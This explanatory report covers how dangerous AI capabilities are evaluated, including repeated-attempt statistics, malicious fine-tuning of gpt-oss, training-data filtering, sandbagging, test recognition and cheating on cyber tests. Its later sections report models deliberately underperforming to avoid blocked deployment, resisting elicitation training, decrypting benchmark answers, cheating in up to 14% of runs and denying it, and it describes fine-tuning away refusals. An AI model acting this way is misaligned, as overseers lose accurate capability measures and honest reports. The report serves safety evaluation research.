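*METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk by METR's Beth Barnes, offers a likely part of the explanation. Agents on these tasks could have eight hours of computing on specialised chips, and METR found that they did much better if it divided this time into separate 30-minute attempts and kept the best result. This helped the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than the first. Anthropic gave its models a single attempt, according to Stein-Perlman. If METR's 0.51 came from its best-of-many results, the two groups were partly measuring different things.

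Google DeepMind's scores changed in the same way. Stein-Perlman reports that the company first gave a model about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

A model's best score over many attempts represents the danger better than its single-attempt score if someone using the model could also try repeatedly. Barnes regards many attempts as fair when a task runs in a sandbox, has a clear measure of success and is easy to restart, such as speeding up a piece of code. She also expects later training to bring single attempts at such tasks up to the level of today's best-of-many. For a similar reason, Anthropic used to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. It expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved.

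Repeated attempts are less realistic when a failure has lasting consequences. An attacker can search a copy of the software for flaws thousands of times in private, but a clumsy attempt to enter a live network may alert its owner. Someone trying to grow a virus may lose weeks of work and scarce materials with each failed attempt. In these cases, evaluators should report the success rate of a single attempt as well as the best result from many, and say how many tries they think an attacker would get.

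The old RE-Bench scores are of little use for judging current systems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in 97% of runs on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which counts each run as either a success or a failure. Because that scale is different, the figure cannot be compared with 0.24 or 0.51.

### The statistics of repeated attempts

If a model fails all 20 independent runs of a task, its true success rate *p* could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, the value at which (1 − *p*)²⁰ equals 5%. Lowering that upper limit below 1% would take 299 runs without a success. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000.

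A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An evaluator who tests the same model 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a model produces eight outputs, each with a 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 57%, and this is the attacker's success rate if they can test them all, for example by checking whether a program crashes. If the attacker has to choose at random, the success rate is still 10%. If they use a scoring model that finds a correct output 60% of the time when there is one, it is 34%. Best-of-many scores therefore overstate the danger when the evaluator has an answer key that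 the attacker lacks.

An average success rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. A model that averages 10% across ten tasks might solve one task every time and the others never, in which case 20 attempts at each task would leave its score at 10%. Or it might solve each task one time in ten, in which case it would solve about 88% of them if given 20 attempts at each. Evaluators should report the success rate for each task so that readers can tell these cases apart.

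Small samples also make results near a threshold uncertain. In one test, Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic had decided that a success rate below 20% would help rule out the ability to do software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. At 95% confidence, however, the true rate could have been as high as 28%. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would succeed in four or fewer of 30 trials about a quarter of the time.

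In such a case, under METR's protocol, the evaluator would either run the tests again until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. An evaluator who runs the tests again has to correct for repeated checking. Someone who checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as they seem reassuring will sometimes stop on a lucky streak, so the real chance of error will exceed 5%.

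### How to tell that effort has levelled off

An evaluator can plot the score against tokens, attempts or days of work and look for the point where it stops rising. But the curve may flatten because of the testing method rather than the model's limits. Barnes describes agents on RE-Bench whose scores levelled off over a single long run, while human experts kept improving. When METR gave the agents more compute for separate short attempts, some of their scores kept rising too.

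Glazunov and Brand similarly found that scores on the advanced memory tests had flattened by 20 attempts with Meta's prompt but were still rising at 40 with Naptime. Doubling the number of steps also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76. When scores flatten, an evaluator should therefore try changing the method rather than only adding attempts.

Records of failed runs are often more informative than the curve. METR's guidance on elicitation (2024) divides the causes of failure into three kinds. Spurious causes are ones the evaluator could easily fix, such as an answer in the wrong format. Evaluators should correct all of these, even during the final test, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or counting the run as a success. Real limitations have no obvious fix. Evaluators should work on them in good faith using practice tasks, then accept the failures that remain in the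 final test. Trade-offs have a fix that works on the current task but may cause problems on others. For example, an instruction to keep working may help an agent that gives up early but trap another in a loop.

Under METR's protocol, evaluators should improve the agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Repeatedly adjusting a scaffold to the final test can make it work only on that test. Someone should then read every run that scored below the maximum and work out why. Evaluators should also check that the model does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. If it fails tasks that should take a person two minutes, the setup is probably broken.

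METR judges whether the effort was sufficient by asking whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. An evaluator can test this by giving a second team a few days with the model and the practice tasks. A 15-point gain would show that the first team stopped too early, while a two-point gain would be some evidence that no easy improvements remain. The number of tasks limits how small a gain the test can detect. With 195 tasks, METR could not be confident about an eight-point gain.

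Evaluators sometimes run out of time before they find a model's best performance. In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did not outperform the best public model it had tested, but METR could not confidently set an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. An evaluator in that position should report the score as a minimum and give the reasons for expecting a higher one.

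### Which attackers the testers can stand in for

When asked how METR could rule out weak elicitation as the reason a model stayed below a threshold, Barnes replied, "Basically we can't." She thinks evaluators can fix obvious mistakes but can't reproduce what a large skilled team or one very good idea might achieve. Redwood has testers stand in for attackers, which replaces this open question with a comparison of the two groups. If testers who are at least as able and persistent as the attackers fail, the attackers will probably fail too.

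The argument is strongest when the attacker works alone. A developer can hire people with more relevant skill, give them a helpful-only model and pay for more computing than most individuals could afford. Redwood adds that testers can read about better scaffolds published by outside researchers as easily as the attacker can, so they need not fall behind if they keep repeating the test.

An attacker's persistence is harder to match. If a test lasts three days, ten people working eight hours a day put in 240 hours, while one attacker working full time for six months puts in about 1,000. The testers' skill may make up for this, but the evaluator has to argue that it does. The testers also have to represent all the lone attackers together, and there may be many. If 1,000 people each try once, with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

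The comparison usually fails when the attacker is a state. A government can assign hundreds of specialists for years, write its own scaffolds and keep them secret. It may also steal the weights and retrain the model. Barnes thinks the need for skilled labour and good data is a real barrier for a terrorist group with a stolen model, but an intelligence service might already have both. A model's failure in tests is therefore weak evidence about what a state could achieve with it. A developer would have to rely on other arguments, such as that its security would prevent the theft or that the state could already do the same harm without the model.

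No group of testers can try as many ideas as the whole research community, where thousands of people try different things and only one has to find something that works and publish it. Meta had a large company's resources and its own security specialists for its cyber tests, yet within two months Glazunov and Brand, working elsewhere, had raised one of the scores twentyfold. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a debugger, a way to run code and room to reason, without retraining it or having any special access to its weights. Anyone who read their post could have copied the idea.

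## Testing what the model could do after retraining by others

Glazunov and Brand did not change GPT-4 Turbo's weights. Even a very good prompt draws mostly on abilities the model already has, but someone who can change the weights can also train away a model's refusals, teach it facts its developer left out, and make it better at using tools. If other people could retrain a model, its developer therefore has to estimate the abilities of versions that do not exist yet.

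This applies most obviously to open-weight models, but thieves or a dishonest employee could also take the weights of a closed one. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers supply training examples and the company adjusts a private copy of the model for them. These services usually screen the examples, but *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which researchers got around the screening. When the paper was written, Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data.

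Bowen and colleagues want developers to test a model both with and without its safeguards, because the two results support different decisions. If the model is dangerous without safeguards but reliably refuses harmful requests with them, the developer may be able to offer it through a monitored service but should not publish the weights. If it lacks dangerous abilities even without safeguards, publishing the weights may be acceptable. But testing a version that never refuses is only a first step, since an attacker could train the model further.

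### Choosing the attacker and the comparison

How dangerous a retrained model becomes depends on who retrains it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write this description before testing. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss an alarming result by deciding afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic.

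Evaluators should match their tests to the attacker's resources and skill. An attacker with little money or skill may only remove the model's refusals. Evaluators can treat this as near certain for any popular open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. A better-equipped attacker might also collect expert material and train the model on it for weeks. To imitate that attacker, evaluators need specialists in both the dangerous field and machine learning.

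Evaluators then compare the retrained model with the original to see how much capability an attacker could add, or with other open-weight models to see how much publication would add to what attackers already have. To judge whether the model is dangerous in absolute terms, they also need a threshold, or at least a reference point such as the performance of human experts.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

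In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the High threshold in that category and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to get it there.

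Their imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $4 an hour, this would cost $8.4 million, also a seven-figure sum, excluding staff and failed experiments.

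The researchers used reinforcement learning, with the same software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without noticeably harming its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking challenges with a browser and a command line. They blocked websites with solutions to the hacking challenges so that the second version couldn't look up the answers.

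The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with human experts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both domains, so a retrained model that did no better than o3 would probably be below High too.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before retraining | Large gains on some tests | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
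| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| OpenAI o3 | One point ahead on one of four internal tests, behind on the rest | Behind on professional-level challenges, by three percentage points |
| Human experts | Ahead on long written questions, behind on finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human results |

The biology tests show why testing only the released version would have been a mistake. On long questions about creating a biological threat, that version scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above OpenAI's estimate of about 20% for human experts. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with far less than a million dollars could therefore probably have gotten much of the same benefit.

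OpenAI had found that earlier models were furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the researchers added training for this skill. On a test of published protocols, every model, including the retrained one, still scored below the median expert's 42%.

In cybersecurity, the model had not been refusing requests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. No model got through any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers also tried training on successful examples and letting the model choose among several actions, but neither method added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. The result was reassuring about gpt-oss but not about its successors, because developers were already working hard to fix those weaknesses for ordinary customers.

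### How the results fed into the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1, which nobody had retrained for the comparison.

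Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still assessing gpt-oss. OpenAI added them to the comparison and decided that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored about as well. The model would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had finished earlier. On a new test about unpublished laboratory protocols, however, gpt-oss beat all three competitors by a statistically significant margin, even before the malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues therefore describe the likely addition to biological risk as small rather than zero.

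The comparison may have overstated how much the release added. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, so those models could probably have done better than their scores indicate. Ideally, evaluators would retrain every model in the same way and give it the same tools, although this multiplies the cost. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because small advances can add up over a series of releases.

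### Objections to the gpt-oss study

One weakness is the assumption about the attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues offer the seven-figure sum as an example and give no evidence about what real attackers would spend, and OpenAI left more detailed cost estimates for later. The assumption probably overstates what a small terrorist group could do, especially as the group would not have OpenAI's training methods, but it may be far too low for a state. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-resourced actors. For example, a biology start-up might do major retraining and publish the new weights, which a much less capable attacker could then download.

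The researchers may also have missed better ways to retrain the model. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and left out important skills, and that their scaffolds were basic. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material before training gpt-oss, and the researchers did not test the effect of putting it back. Better methods and sources of training data have also appeared since. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning open models on outputs from safeguarded ones can help raise their abilities. The risk from a model therefore depends partly on which other models are available.

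METR's most serious remaining concern was OpenAI's threshold for calling a model High. By the time of the study, o3 had already beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so much of the judgement that o3 was below High depended on the fourth, which tested finding errors in protocols. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 was below the threshold.

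OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from outside reviewers, and these led it to add training data and a new test. The study had faults, but Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release.

### Making a model harder to retrain for harm

A developer could also try to build a model that resists harmful retraining. Most attempts have added protection after the main training, for example by teaching the model to refuse or by disrupting its internal processing of dangerous subjects. Casper and colleagues report that even the best of these defences fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent testers attack them. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

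One explanation is that this later training hides knowledge without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning the knowledge in the first place. They removed documents on weapons-related biology from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. In one version of the filter, the researchers discarded everything the program flagged, which was 8% to 9% of documents. In the other, for the last part of training, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

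The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly broke those added defences, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge.

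Filtered models did well on questions about the removed subjects when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing stopped it from using the passage, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. An attacker could get around filtering in the same way by connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could often find the information without AI. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model with no background in a subject may be worse at searching for information about it, just as novices are worse at this than experts, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

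O'Brien and colleagues themselves ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the protection would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model. The data may be the main obstacle. The stand-in material in *Deep Ignorance* came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An evaluator should estimate the cost of data and expertise separately from the cost of computing, which alone is a poor guide to who could carry out the attack.

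Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers of such models already leave out some viral data as a precaution. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins, especially the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

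Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then periodically used some of them to push the model away from predicting medical text. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the 1-billion-parameter model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The attacker needed about three times as much text as with filtering alone for their smallest model and about twenty times as much for their largest, which is encouraging because real systems are larger still.

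However, the absolute amounts are tiny. By the researchers' rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. With longer fine-tuning, the model's scores on medical questions also matched those of a model protected by a finer filter, which removes individual words instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposed that method. It is also uncertain how well results about medical facts in small models apply to a frontier agent that can reason and look things up.

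Partly filtering a model's training data may do little to limit what it can do. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. A developer that wants credit for filtering should measure its effect by retraining the finished model, because the amount of data removed does not show how much knowledge is left.

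### Why publishing weights cannot be undone

If a developer finds a problem in a model it runs on its own servers, it can repair or withdraw the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could remove the official copy, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it. OpenAI also cannot see what those people do with the model, and they can switch off any separate filter supplied with it.

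A test of an open-weight model therefore has to remain valid for much longer. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a way to make a particular model dangerous, the chance over five years is about 23%. Once someone finds a way to do this with an open-weight model, the developer can only warn people and help them prepare.

People who favour publishing weights argue that it has large benefits, many of them hard to get any other way. Outside researchers can examine and modify a model directly, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Open models also keep power from concentrating in a few companies. OpenAI expects them to be especially useful in global health, where cost and privacy can rule out a commercial service. In cybersecurity, open models let more people look for weaknesses and build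 defences.

Supporters of release can also cite irreversibility in its favor. Attackers who already have an open-weight model will keep it whatever the next developer does. If a new model is no more dangerous than the one they have, withholding it would give the public little protection and deny people its benefits. This argument was a large part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss.

Opponents reply that this argument depends on somebody else having gone first, and that each release makes the next one easier to justify. Zhang also doubts that open access will help defenders as much as attackers. An attacker needs only one weakness, whereas a defender has to protect against all of them and may not trust AI tools enough to use them on important systems. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

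A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, but if it waits, it can still publish them later. This is a good reason to demand a larger safety margin for open weights than for a hosted model, and to consider giving a limited group access first. However, during the delay, researchers and users go without the model's benefits, and a less careful developer may publish a similar model anyway.

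The case for publishing gpt-oss was fairly strong because the retrained model mostly performed worse than a closed model that OpenAI already considered below High, and similar open models existed. Developers of the best open-weight models will find this argument harder to make in late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's cyber ranges, and AISI's results do not show how much more capable retraining could make it.

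## Checking whether the model is underperforming or cheating

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied on a retrained model's scores, which were useful only if they reflected what the model could do. A model can score below its real ability even after careful prompting and retraining, which makes it look safer than it is. It can also score above its real ability by cheating.

### How a score can be too low or too high

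Sandbagging means that a model performs below its real ability on a test, whether by its own strategy or because someone trained it to. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. These are two of the five problems that evaluators look for:

| Problem | Effect on the score | What the evaluator would see | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Lowers it | The model declines, or answers only the harmless parts | Run a helpful-only version |
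| Imitation of weaker human work | Lowers it | Competent, conventional work, no better than the human examples the model learned from | Reward good results instead of resemblance to human work |
| Sandbagging | Lowers it | Failures on tasks easier than others the model can do, or nothing unusual | Train the model on similar tasks |
| Evaluation awareness | Lowers or raises it | Comments about a test, or different behaviour in tests and ordinary use | Change what the model can infer about the test |
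| Cheating | Raises it | A correct answer without the work that should have led to it | Read the transcript |

Refusals are usually easy to spot, but imitation is less obvious because the model appears to be trying. Redwood Research gives the example of asking a model to fool a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. The model might write what a person would write in reply instead of working out how best to fool the probe. If it failed, evaluators would then learn little about its ability.

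### Comparing the score with other results

One check for sandbagging is to compare a model's score with the trend across earlier models. If three successive models scored 20%, 35% and 50% on a set of hacking tasks, a score of 15% from a stronger fourth model would need explaining. Redwood thinks models that had only just begun to sandbag would struggle to keep their scores on a smooth curve. But many abilities improve unevenly, so a score of 45% from the fourth model could be ordinary variation.

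Evaluators can also compare related abilities. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that writes difficult programs but fails at simple exploits looks suspicious. This check assumes that evaluators can predict which tasks will be difficult for a model. They sometimes can't. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its medium ones. A model may also have weak scores in only one subject because its developer filtered that subject out of the training data, rather than because it is sandbagging.

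Redwood argues that sandbagging would be hard for a model to sustain. If the model underperformed on only a few tasks, its results would look odd. If it underperformed on many, developers would train it to improve, because they want those abilities for ordinary work. The argument is fairly strong for programming, which developers measure constantly. It is weaker for unusual, rarely measured abilities, because evaluators would not know what score to expect.

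When Redwood made this argument, it thought models could barely reason about sandbagging, so evaluators could treat it as unlikely. That assumption is no longer safe. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which includes a test where its model o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. The released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for a version from before safety training. The test gave o3 a reason to do badly, so the rate in ordinary tests is probably lower.

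If a model threw away 10.8% of its answers at random, a true score of 80% would fall to about 71%. Evaluators could detect this by asking each question several times and looking for inconsistent answers, but this method would miss a model that failed the same questions every time.

### Training the model to see whether its score jumps

Training the model is a more direct check for underperformance. The evaluator records the model's score, trains it on tasks similar to those in the test, then measures its score on tasks not used in training. A jump from 10% to 70% after a handful of examples would suggest that the model already had the ability, because so few examples are unlikely to teach it. If the score rose slowly over thousands of examples, the model more likely learned the ability during training.

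The evaluator doesn't always need to know which of these happened. If a little training makes a model dangerous and attackers could do the same training, the higher score is the one that matters. But the cause affects how far to trust other results, since a model that deliberately underperformed on one test may have done so on others.

Redwood sets out two assumptions behind this check. The first is that a model that underperforms on the test would also underperform during training, so training has something to correct. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and the model sandbags on only one of them. If the evaluator trains on five tasks chosen at random and tests on the other five, there is a 50% chance that training doesn't include the sandbagged task. The second is that training rewards better performance and the model improves as a result.

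### Experiments with models built to underperform

Researchers can test these assumptions on models that they know are hiding an ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which showed certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a weaker model. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) recounts that reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden abilities. It also cites a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, who tried several methods on password-locked models and found that fine-tuning generally worked better than putting examples in the prompt.

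AISI's 2025 sandbagging audit tested whether experts could tell which models were underperforming. Intelligibberish's *The Defeat Device* reports that the experts could read transcripts, train the models and examine their internal workings. They classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase, and two in the second, when they had more tools.

Five models are too few to support the article's claim that the experts did worse than a coin flip, since someone guessing at random would get two or fewer right half the time. But testers who were right 90% of the time would score that low less than 1% of the time, so the audit is good evidence that the experts could not reliably identify sandbagging. Recovering a hidden ability through training may be easier than identifying a sandbagger. But training can also improve a model that was already doing its best, so a higher score afterwards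 does not show that the model had been holding back.

Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could resist training meant to bring out its abilities. They fine-tuned reasoning models to underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then tried to recover those abilities with reinforcement learning. The biosecurity experiment imitated the method OpenAI had used on gpt-oss. The models continued to score low on the chosen tasks while performing well on related ones.

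This can happen because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. In one common method, the model tries the same task several times, and training strengthens whatever led to the better results. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds one time in 1,000 has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight attempts. A flat score during training could therefore mean the model lacks the ability or that it almost never showed it.

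Other checks worked better. Jang and colleagues could detect the underperformance with monitors that read the models' reasoning, with monitors that were given only their actions, and by adding random noise to the models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that something was suppressing its performance. Fine-tuning on examples of normal work quickly restored the hidden abilities.

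An evaluator should not rely on reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's cybersecurity result for gpt-oss is more convincing because the researchers also trained the model on successful examples, which barely improved its performance.

The researchers had taught their model to underperform, so the experiment shows that a model can resist this kind of training, but not that any model has done so on its own. They also examined frontier models that had not been taught to underperform. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, especially if they found it while working rather than in their instructions. Jang and colleagues concluded that these models were limited less by their ability to reason about holding back than by their tendency to act on that reasoning.

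### Where training is weaker evidence

Researchers disagree about how much a low score means if it stays low after training. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, whose argument Redwood discusses, thinks fine-tuning on examples might fail mainly because a model deliberately interferes with the learning process. On this view, if a model cannot interfere in this way, a low score after fine-tuning is strong evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. The password-locked models support this view, as does the 2026 experiment, in which good examples easily restored the abilities.

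Redwood is more worried about ordinary failures. Fine-tuning on human examples works only if people can do the task about as well as the model can. If people grade the model's work instead, they have to be able to tell its best work from weaker work. Otherwise, the training may teach the model to copy weaker work or exploit the graders' mistakes. People can make up for some of this by taking longer, such as spending a week checking what an AI agent produced in five minutes, but that becomes harder as models improve.

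The problem already affects some biology tests. The best models outscore experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions, so training a model to imitate those experts could make it worse. In cybersecurity, a program can check whether an agent reached its target, so evaluators can reward success without knowing how to achieve it themselves. A low score after training is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't hack than that it can't design a new pathogen, where checking one answer might take months of laboratory work.

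### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that the company's newer models can often recognise when they are being tested. Models can develop this ability without being taught it. OpenAI studied a part of o3's training that improved its capabilities, before safety training began. Over this period, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, although o3 came to reason more about grading and oversight in both.

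How a model interprets a test's purpose can affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on a set of safety tests. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the user as testing its limits. A model could therefore score low on a test of a dangerous ability because it misclassified the task as a test of its safeguards.

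OpenAI found a similar effect in agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real-world situations. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use, so recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer than it is.

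Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to cheat less when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

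Evaluators can easily repeat this check with their own tasks, but small effects take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as Fable 5.2's, an evaluator would need about 30 runs with the line and 30 without. For a drop as small as Fable 5.1's, the evaluator would need about 2,400 of each.

A more realistic test gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes taking real conversations with a recent model, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. This helps show how the new model will usually behave, but it is less useful for testing dangerous capabilities. Ordinary conversations rarely include anything like a long cyberattack, so evaluators still have to invent most of those tasks.

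Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it examined, and used probes to look for unstated awareness. Researchers can also suppress awareness by altering a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists this as a remedy, along with realistic tests and keeping information about evaluations out of the training data. But suppressing all awareness at once could have unpredictable effects, because a model that believes it is in a capability test behaves differently from one that believes it is in a safety test.

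### Cheating on cyber tests

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information online, and a decrypted answer does not show that ability.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as trying to reach a goal through an action that breaks the rules or falls outside the scope of the task. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive anyone. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had attempted it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model:

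| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the difference between the highest and lowest cheating rates is too large to be due to chance, but the three OpenAI models' rates are too close to rank them. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more.

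The rates count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing its capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks. However, the results for Fable 5.2 suggest that a model that rarely cheats in a recognisable test may cheat more often in ordinary use.

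### Finding and scoring the runs with cheating

AISI used another AI model to review the reasoning and actions in every run. Staff adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. It still misses some, so the published rates are minimums. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate corresponds to about 60 runs, but if the monitor caught 80% of the cheating, the true number would be about 75, or 16% of runs.

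Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the actions that AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

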